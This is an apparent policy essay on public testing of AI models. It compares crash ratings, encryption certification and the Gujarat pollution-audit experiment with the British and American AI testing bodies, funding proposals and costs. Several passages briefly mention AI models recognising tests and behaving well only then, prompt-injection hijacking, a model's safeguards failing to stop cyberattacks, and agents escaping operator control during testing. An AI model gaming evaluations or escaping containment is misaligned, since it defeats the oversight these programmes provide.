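Car buyers cannot test a car's crash safety themselves, so government programmes such as the American New Car Assessment Program crash-test cars and publish the results as star ratings, which are much easier to use than a table of error rates. Manufacturers know the test procedure in advance and can design their cars to do well in it. This is less of a problem than training an AI model on the test questions, because a structure that protects a dummy in a frontal crash will also protect people in similar crashes on the road, though it may not help them in kinds of crash that the programme doesn't test.

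It is hard to tell how many lives crash-test ratings save. Seat-belt laws, better roads and better emergency care also reduce deaths, so a fall in deaths after a government introduces ratings is weak evidence that the ratings caused it. A more convincing study would take a programme that added a new type of crash test and compare cars whose makers had time to redesign them for it with cars whose makers did not.

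A government can also require its own agencies to buy tested products. American federal agencies generally have to encrypt sensitive data with cryptographic modules (hardware or software) validated by a programme that NIST runs with the Canadian government. The vendor pays an accredited private laboratory to test the module, and the government reviews the laboratory's report. A laboratory can find faults that an ordinary buyer would not notice, such as keys that are too easy to guess.

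The disadvantage is delay. A certificate covers one version of the module, so a vendor that repairs a security flaw may have to submit the repaired version for another review. In the meantime, an agency may have to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate. The same rule would be harder to apply to AI models, which developers update far more often.

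### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay a tester comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 a court order there has required factories with a high potential for pollution to have their emissions audited every year. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year and sends the report to the state's pollution regulator.

The audit system had many safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports. Even so, people did not trust it. Factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

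Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative together with the regulator. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that required this kind of audit and randomly assigned about half to a new scheme for 2009 and 2010. The rest continued to choose their own auditors.

The scheme made four changes:

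- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

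Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants outside the scheme, which those plants' auditors had not expected. The auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would look legal without attracting attention.

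| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants in the new scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to the engineers | 19% | 14% |

The scheme cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked for plants inside and outside the scheme at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants inside it. This makes it unlikely that the scheme simply attracted more honest auditors.

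Duflo and colleagues also measured emissions themselves about six months after the last audits, and found them 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the scheme. The difference was mainly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. This result is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants outside the scheme account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11.

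Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Plants with lower readings apparently did little to cut pollution because an honest report was unlikely to bring a serious penalty. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in less than 10% of cases.

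The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. When the bonus for accuracy began, reported pollution at plants in the scheme rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that the bonus helped. But everyone in the scheme received it at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the rest. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have worked, because auditors could have kept the money and gone on inventing readings. They tentatively estimate that the scheme cost $1,300 per plant, including new pollution equipment, and produced benefits of $7,300.

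3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the study, reports that the regulator adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking in a revised audit scheme dated January 2015. It attributes the adoption partly to unusual local conditions, including court supervision and widespread agreement that the old system had failed. It gives no figures on how well the revised scheme has worked. Duflo and colleagues had warned that results could weaken over time, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

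### How far AI models meet the same conditions

These programmes suggest several conditions for successful public testing. The tester needs something stable to measure and a test that the maker cannot train on. The maker should not control the tester's pay, the results should be public, and somebody has to act on them. AI testing meets some of these conditions much better than others.

**A stable quantity** NIST could rerun its 2013 test five years later because the task, finding a face in a database, hadn't changed and the test was still hard enough to separate good software from bad. AI benchmarks now stop being useful within months, as SWE-Bench Pro did. An operator's own task is more stable. A wrong dose in a discharge letter will still be wrong in five years, whichever model writes the letter, so a public collection of test cases for hospitals could stay useful for much longer than a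 test of how well models can hack. Doctors would still have to revise it when medical guidelines change.

TREC dealt with change by adding tests in new areas, such as spam, video and the search for evidence in lawsuits. Continuing to add tests requires a permanent team with a yearly budget, which a single grant to build one benchmark would not pay for.

TREC was valuable largely because anyone could reuse its collections. If an AI evaluator published its questions and answers in the same way, developers' next models would probably learn them in training. In its face recognition tests, NIST kept the photographs secret by running the software itself. To do the same with a frontier model, an evaluator would need the model's weights, which the developer is unlikely to hand over unless protected environments like the one Anthropic and UK AISI have tried can be made to work for large models.

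A public body can publish practice cases and keep the real test cases secret, as long as the developer promises not to train on what it sees during the test.

The fact that a test is taking place also has to be secret. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could have switched on its filters for the day. The engineers' unannounced visits made this harder. Leaving a test unannounced is less effective with an AI model that can recognise a test from the wording of the questions.

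Independent payment of auditors is the part of the Gujarat scheme that governments could copy most easily. They could collect a levy from developers and pay auditors from it. The Illinois law still lets the developer pay the auditor, just as factories in Gujarat paid their own auditors before the experiment.

Random assignment would be harder for AI evaluation. In the first year of the experiment, the 42 audit firms working in the sample all did much the same job. AI evaluators are fewer and more specialised, so a group that tests for biological risks could not simply take over an audit of hacking ability.

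Rechecks would also have to be more frequent. An auditor in the Gujarat scheme who falsified the readings at ten plants, each with a 20% chance of a recheck, would have had about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of escaping every recheck. At the same recheck rate, an AI auditor who falsified audits for only two clients would escape 64% of the time. To bring that down to 11%, a public body would have to recheck about two-thirds of all audits, or about seven a year for ten developers with one annual audit each. Those rechecks would cost between $2 million and $4 million a year at the price Brundage and colleagues estimate for an AAL-1 audit. The developer would also have to keep the tested version of the model available until the second auditor had finished.

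It is technically possible to publish results for AI models by name, as NIST did for face recognition. A ranking of how often models get doses wrong, for example, would not reveal anything dangerous. The obstacle in the United States is political, because the administration has banned publication of the testing centre's assessments. A table of AI models would also go out of date sooner than one of face recognition software, perhaps within three months.

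**Somebody has to act on the result.** Federal buyers of encryption must use validated products, and the dirtiest factories in Gujarat faced a regulator that could cut off their power. No comparable rule makes American hospitals or AI developers act on the government's tests of AI models. Discouragingly, factories slightly above the pollution limit went on polluting about as much as before, even after auditors began to report their pollution honestly. Hospitals may respond more than those factories did, since a hospital that ignores a bad result puts its own patients at risk. Developers are more like the factories when the harm would fall on outsiders.

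The earlier programmes offer the least guidance on attackers who adapt. Auditors and factory managers in Gujarat could cheat, but the waste water they tested did not adapt to the instruments. An attacker who wants a hospital's AI system to leak records will keep trying new methods after the test is over. Encryption is the closest parallel because it also has to withstand attackers, but a certificate does not show that it can resist attacks invented later. A public programme for AI security would have to keep paying people to attack systems that had already passed.

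## Government testing bodies and proposals for more public funding

Britain and the United States each have a public body that tests frontier AI models, sometimes before release. Both started in the same year with similar aims, but the British one now has several times the funding and appears to have more influence. Members of Congress have proposed a larger budget for the American one, and researchers have proposed new institutions to work alongside it.

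### The British institute and the American centre

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts that at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, while Transformer reported in July that UK AISI had almost six times the American centre's funding. The ratios differ because Transformer counts about $15 million for the American centre in 2026, including half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. UK AISI's annual budget is therefore probably between $80 million (eight times $10 million) and $90 million (six times $15 million).

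UK AISI also has more than three times the staff, but its budget per employee is still up to twice as large. This leaves more for computing and for salaries that can compete with the developers'.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | Roughly $80 million to $90 million | $10 million, or about $15 million in 2026 with the loan |
| Staff | More than three times CAISSI's | A small team with strong technical experts |
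| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Output | Several findings in OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them published |
| Direct regulatory power | None | None |
| Ties to political leaders | Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister | Staff report informally to a White House office |

UK AISI and the American centre have both found problems that developers then fixed, but the most recent evidence favours UK AISI. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from the American centre. Transformer concludes that the British institute is better at this work. That may be right, but developers choose what to include in a system card, and the American centre may have reported flaws that nobody made public.

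UK AISI's influence probably comes from its ties to government as well as its money. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps British organisations defend their networks, and its findings feed into the work of regulators. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. These ties mean the institute isn't independent of the government, although it is more independent of developers than a private evaluator that needs their fees.

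The European Union has given its testing body more legal power. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, can evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the developer's information is insufficient or if the model may pose a systemic risk. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access. Britain, the United States, the EU and several other governments formed an international network of testing bodies in November 2024. Its members have run joint tests, which help show whether two teams get the same result from the same model, but the network has no power over developers.

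### The American centre in 2026

CAISSI, then called CAISI, began the year with basic guidance on testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to running benchmarks, was open for comment until 31 March and noted that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge.

In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House removed him four days later, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. Chris Fall replaced him.

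In May the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the agreements cover joint research and tests before and after release. The announcement then disappeared from the government's website. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, says White House officials told the centre to take it down while they finished an executive order on AI security.

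President Trump signed that order, number 14409, on 2 June. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a new process for testing models before release:

1. Security agencies develop a classified set of tests for how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on exceeds the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials. A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
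3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
4. The developer and the government choose those trusted partners together, and the partners use the model to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Thirty days is longer than many outside evaluators get. But developers do not have to take part, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for new models. The order provides no new money and does not mention CAISI, only its parent institute, NIST, whose director is one of several officials the security agencies must consult. Some officials complained to the Wall Street Journal that the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

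About a week after the order, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the order. The centre continued testing models for the government.

The halt was not complete. On 17 July NIST (2026) released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. That month the centre and UK AISI also published preliminary results for Kimi K3, another Chinese model. In their tests, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The instruction may therefore apply mainly to reports on American models, though the administration has not explained it. The reports on Chinese models have also become less complete. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) complained that these reports no longer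 cover propaganda and censorship, which the centre was supposed to study under *America's AI Action Plan*.

Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the centre as well. In August the White House finalised the voluntary testing framework the order had called for, but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

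The centre took its present name in the autumn, after another executive order required agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By November it still had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

NIST still publishes guidance on methods. On 24 November, it released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to uplift studies, which measure how much an AI model helps people do something. It invited comments until 22 February. A standard would be useful if it persuaded researchers and funders to plan larger studies than the Boston biology trial.

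### Whether closeness to the White House helps

Critics of the informal reporting fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Others told the Associated Press that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Events in June give the second view some support. The government placed export controls on Anthropic, which then withdrew Mythos and Fable. Gold (2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*) reported that the White House also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small number of approved partners at first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before its withdrawal, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on the model's capabilities. But according to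 Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle for influence between people close to the president, and the tests had little effect on it. A centre with better access to those people might have had more effect on the decision.

The British example also supports this, since Leung's job as the prime minister's adviser gives UK AISI a direct route to the head of government. But UK AISI's findings also appear in developers' system cards, where outsiders can compare them with what the government does. If CAISSI gives its findings only to the White House, outsiders can't tell whether officials acted on them, ignored them or asked for changes.

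The episode also directly affected companies that wanted to use GPT-5.6 in June, because they could not find out from any published rule whether or when they would get access. Brad Carson, who runs a political group that campaigns for AI safety, told CNN that the government should be able to recall dangerous models but called the process "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Weak testing institutions can delay deployment because officials who have no agreed test and threshold may restrict a model as a precaution, and firms that were ready to use it have to wait. Surveys of firms' attitudes would miss this kind of delay.

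Formal testing can cause delays too. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and innovation, whichever agency ran it. A fixed 30-day period at least lets developers and their customers plan.

### What operators lose when results stay secret

In the earlier example, the hypothetical hospital's decision to deploy depends heavily on what the government publishes. The hospital considers a 1% and a 10% yearly chance of a serious failure equally likely, and it will deploy only if a test that is right 80% of the time brings its average estimate below 4%.

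Suppose the government runs this test on every system in secret, and no developer releases a system that fails. The hospital never sees a result, but it knows that any system on the market has passed. The chance of failure is then 2.8%, so the hospital deploys, and secrecy does no harm in this case.

Now suppose that participation is voluntary, developers submit only half of their systems, and nobody discloses which half. Out of every 100 systems, 50 reach the market untested, of which 25 are the safer kind. Of the 50 that the government tests, 25 pass, and 20 of those are the safer kind. The hospital is choosing from 75 systems, 45 of which are safer. That gives it 60% confidence and a 4.6% chance of failure, so it declines to deploy, as it would have without any testing. Developers would have to submit more than about 71% of their systems before the hospital would deploy.

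Publishing the list of tested systems would solve the problem in this example, since the hospital could choose one of them and return to 2.8%. The government would not have to reveal any test questions.

The real process offers operators less than the example does. The NSA's tests measure how well a model can attack other computers, not how well a hospital's system protects patient records, so even full publication of the results would be more useful to the government than to the hospital. A model above the threshold has not failed, because the developer can still release it. The framework is not public, so a hospital cannot find out what participating developers have agreed to do.

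Some of the material has to stay secret, but the centre's earlier reports show that it can still publish a useful summary. In June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. His letter says the centre's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

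CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of what such a report offers an operator. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. A hospital might consider such a model because its patient records would never have to leave the building. The hospital would learn from the assessment that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities are similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. It would also learn that GLM-5.2 may resist hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

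The centre plots capability on a scale where 400 points correspond to ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half of a set of tasks (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher would solve about 91% of them (odds of 10 to 1), and a model 200 points higher would solve about 76%. The chart includes error bars, which most of the academic benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed would not have had.

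The hospital still would not learn how often GLM-5.2 gets a dose wrong. NIST also warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if the model did well in the tests. But the report would help the hospital narrow its choices, and the hospital has no equally recent government report on the American models it is more likely to buy.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro only because it had access to them, and the classified tests could have similar faults. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the engineer Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

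### Programmes that reach operators

CAISSI's description of its work gives hospitals little reason to expect help with their questions. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, and concentrates on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Errors in discharge letters fall outside that focus. The centre also works on guidelines for securing AI systems, which are more relevant to an operator.

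NIST has a separate programme that could be more useful. In July 2026 it launched a testbed that evaluates models on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Sequestered data are test cases that developers never see, like the photographs in NIST's face recognition tests. If NIST expands the testbed to include tasks such as writing discharge letters, it could provide the shared dialysis test that no single hospital will pay for.

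Executive Order 14409 also directs the Department of Homeland Security to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get AI security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It directs the Treasury to set up a body in which the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure can voluntarily work together to find software flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes. These measures may protect a hospital from attackers who use AI, whether or not the hospital uses AI itself, but they won't show whether the hospital's own AI system is safe.

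CAISSI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA also published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent escapes its operator's control during training or testing. The practices include watching for unexpected activity, shutting the agent down, and confirming that it is contained before resuming work. Developers that follow them are less likely to repeat the breach of Hugging Face, and the companies they might otherwise harm would benefit without paying anything.

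### A larger budget for CAISSI

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June, would write CAISSI's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That is twice what Congress gives it now but only about a third more than it had in 2026 with the loan. Some lawmakers wanted more, but House rules keep a bill like this from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million at the time.

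A legal basis could matter more than the extra money. The administration can currently change the centre's name, tasks and director at any time, which may deter recruits who could earn far more at a developer. The bill would not force developers to cooperate. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that, if it passed, the centre could do its present work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

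The Great American AI Act, a draft by representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million for CAISSI. If Congress provided that sum every year, CAISSI would have slightly more funding than UK AISI, but providing it would require a separate appropriations law. By July the draft had little chance of passing intact in that Congress, because it would also have overridden state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept.

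The same draft would move CAISSI out of NIST and let it license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The audits would resemble those that Illinois will require from 2028, but a federal body would decide who is qualified to do them.

Some members of Congress would rather place the centre outside the Commerce Department, whose main mission, economic growth, can conflict with issuing warnings about profitable products. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and national security experience, so it could probably test dangerous capabilities well. But it would also likely classify more of its findings, so hospitals would have access to even fewer of them.

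### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal intermediary between developers and auditors. The body would accredit private auditors against minimum standards, collect a fee from developers who opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The auditors would do the testing under government oversight.

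Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this to direct testing by an agency partly because they expect two Supreme Court cases to make agencies less able to give neutral technical judgments. *Loper Bright* ended the rule that courts should defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. CAISSI's experience in 2026 supports their concern about political influence, but a federal clearinghouse could face the same pressure, because a president who can replace its leaders can also influence which auditors they accredit.

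The proposal has better experimental support than any other, because the successful scheme in Gujarat also stopped factories from choosing and paying their own auditors. But assigning auditors may achieve much less without rechecks like those in Gujarat, so a clearinghouse would need money to repeat some audits.

The cost need not be high. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, a basic yearly audit of ten frontier developers would cost $3 million to $6 million in total. Suppose running the clearinghouse and rechecking audits costs another $5 million. Each developer would pay $0.5 million of that if all ten join, or $1 million if only five do.

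The bigger weakness is that the fee is optional. A developer that expects a bad report can stay out, and the clearinghouse would then mostly audit companies that already take the most care. Operators could treat a refusal to join as a warning sign, but they have few frontier developers to choose from. The federal government could make membership more valuable by buying AI systems only from members.

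In a more limited proposal, Liu suggests that the Defense Department ask federally funded research centres to check the NSA's classified tests. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, are non-profits that work almost entirely for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Officials would still make the final decision. The extra check would take time and resources, and the centres might hesitate to criticise the departments that fund them.

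Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This would be cheap and would help operators more directly than a second opinion on a classified test. A utility or bank could find out what it has to do to get early access to a new model, and could object if the government turned it down for no good reason.

### Money for research

Several organisations have proposed public funding for new ways to test and build AI systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* argues in part that low public trust will slow useful applications, citing a poll in which 32% of Americans said they trust AI. Polls of the public are weak evidence about what hospitals and banks will do. The need for better methods is a more convincing reason for funding, since nobody can yet tell reliably whether a model behaves well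 only because it has recognised a test.

In the largest proposal, the New Lines Institute (2026) calls for the federal government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in "neuro-symbolic" AI for safety-critical uses. These systems combine a trained neural network with explicit rules that people can read and check. For example, a hospital could use a neural network to read a doctor's notes and a fixed rule to block any dose above the limit for a dialysis patient. Engineers could test the rule for every possible dose, so the hospital would not need 300,000 failure-free trials to trust that part of the system. CAISI would set up working groups to decide how to measure these systems' safety.

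The $1.5 billion is $300 million a year, or 30 times CAISSI's allocation. Most of it would pay for building safer systems rather than testing the ones that operators can buy now. The rules would also be reliable only if the network gave them correct information. If the network misses the word "dialysis" in the notes, the rule will approve the wrong dose.

| Proposal | What it would buy | Cost | What it leaves unsolved |
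|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | A legal basis and a slightly larger budget for CAISSI | $20 million | Developers can still refuse access or ignore findings |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Government testing on a British scale, and licensed auditors | $100 million | Developers need not follow the auditors' advice |
| Clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) | Auditors that developers do not choose | An opt-in fee paid by developers | The least careful developers can stay out |
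| Outside check on classified tests (Federation of American Scientists) | Experts who can catch the NSA's mistakes | Staff time at existing research centres, and some delay | Operators still see no results |
| New Lines Institute | Systems with parts that engineers can check completely | $1.5 billion over five years | How to test the frontier models already in use |

### How much a programme would have to achieve

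Nobody can show that any of these sums is the right one. It is easier to calculate how much a programme would have to achieve to pay for itself. It breaks even when

C = Δp × L + n × v

C is the yearly cost, and Δp is how much the programme lowers the yearly chance of a major AI accident or attack. L is the loss such an event would cause, n is the number of operators that can use the results, and v is what the results are worth to each operator per year.

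In this example, which uses invented figures, a major event would cost $10 billion and usable results would be worth $50,000 a year to an operator.

| Yearly cost | Break-even through prevention alone | Break-even through operators alone |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 0.2 percentage points off the yearly risk | 400 operators |
| $100 million | 1 percentage point | 2,000 operators |
| $300 million | 3 percentage points | 6,000 operators |

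A programme can also combine the two. For instance, a $100 million programme could lower the yearly risk by half a percentage point and help 1,000 operators.

These requirements look modest for the smaller budgets. A 0.2-point reduction means preventing one $10 billion event every 500 years on average, and 400 operators is less than a tenth of the hospitals in the United States. But if operators never see the results, n is close to zero, and the programme has to recover its budget through prevention alone. Prevention depends on developers and officials acting on the findings, and at present nobody can make them do so. A programme would not break even at any budget if it neither published its results nor influenced releases.

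The result depends heavily on L. If the worst event that testing could realistically prevent costs $1 billion, a $100 million programme has to lower the yearly risk by 10 percentage points to break even, which few people would expect of it. Anyone who doubts that AI could cause very large disasters should therefore prefer to fund tests for operators, while someone who takes the largest risks seriously can justify heavy spending on classified tests, if those tests change decisions.

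### Objections to public funding

Public funding might replace private spending on tests. If taxpayers pay for tests that developers would have run anyway, the developers save money and nobody learns anything new. If, for example, 40% of a $100 million programme replaces private testing, only $60 million funds additional tests, and all of the programme's benefits have to come from those.

ARI points out that medical research funded by the National Institutes of Health led to more biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. The comparison fits research on new methods, which is a public good, but it fits routine tests less well, because developers already run benchmarks on their own models and a government would add little by repeating them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, told the Associated Press that the role of government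 testing is unclear if developers are also hiring outside evaluators. One reasonable role is running classified cyber tests, because private evaluators generally lack access to the intelligence needed to design them. Another is funding the shared hospital tests, because nobody pays for them now.

A public tester may also become too friendly with the companies it tests. CAISI describes itself as the industry's main point of contact in the government, and its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Like private evaluators, it needs developers' goodwill to see unreleased models. OpenAI has lobbied for the centre to get more resources and responsibilities. It may value competent testing, or it may prefer dealing with a civilian agency it knows to dealing with security officials who might hold back its models. More money would make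 CAISI better at testing but would not make it less dependent on developers' goodwill. A legal right to examine models, such as the European AI Office has, would do more to reduce that dependence.

The last objection is that a government test could make operators too confident. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests check only whether the final booking is correct, so an agent can pass even if it made a serious mistake along the way, such as sending the customer's passport details to the wrong website. If the vendor could advertise that the government had tested the agent, many buyers would assume someone had checked for such mistakes.

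As public testing becomes better known, fewer buyers will ask what the tests covered, and more may wrongly assume that a tested model is safe for their use. A hospital might see that the government examined a model for 30 days and conclude that its patient records are safe, although the testers tested only whether the model could break into a power station. Government testers could reduce this risk by listing, with every result, the common uses they did not examine.
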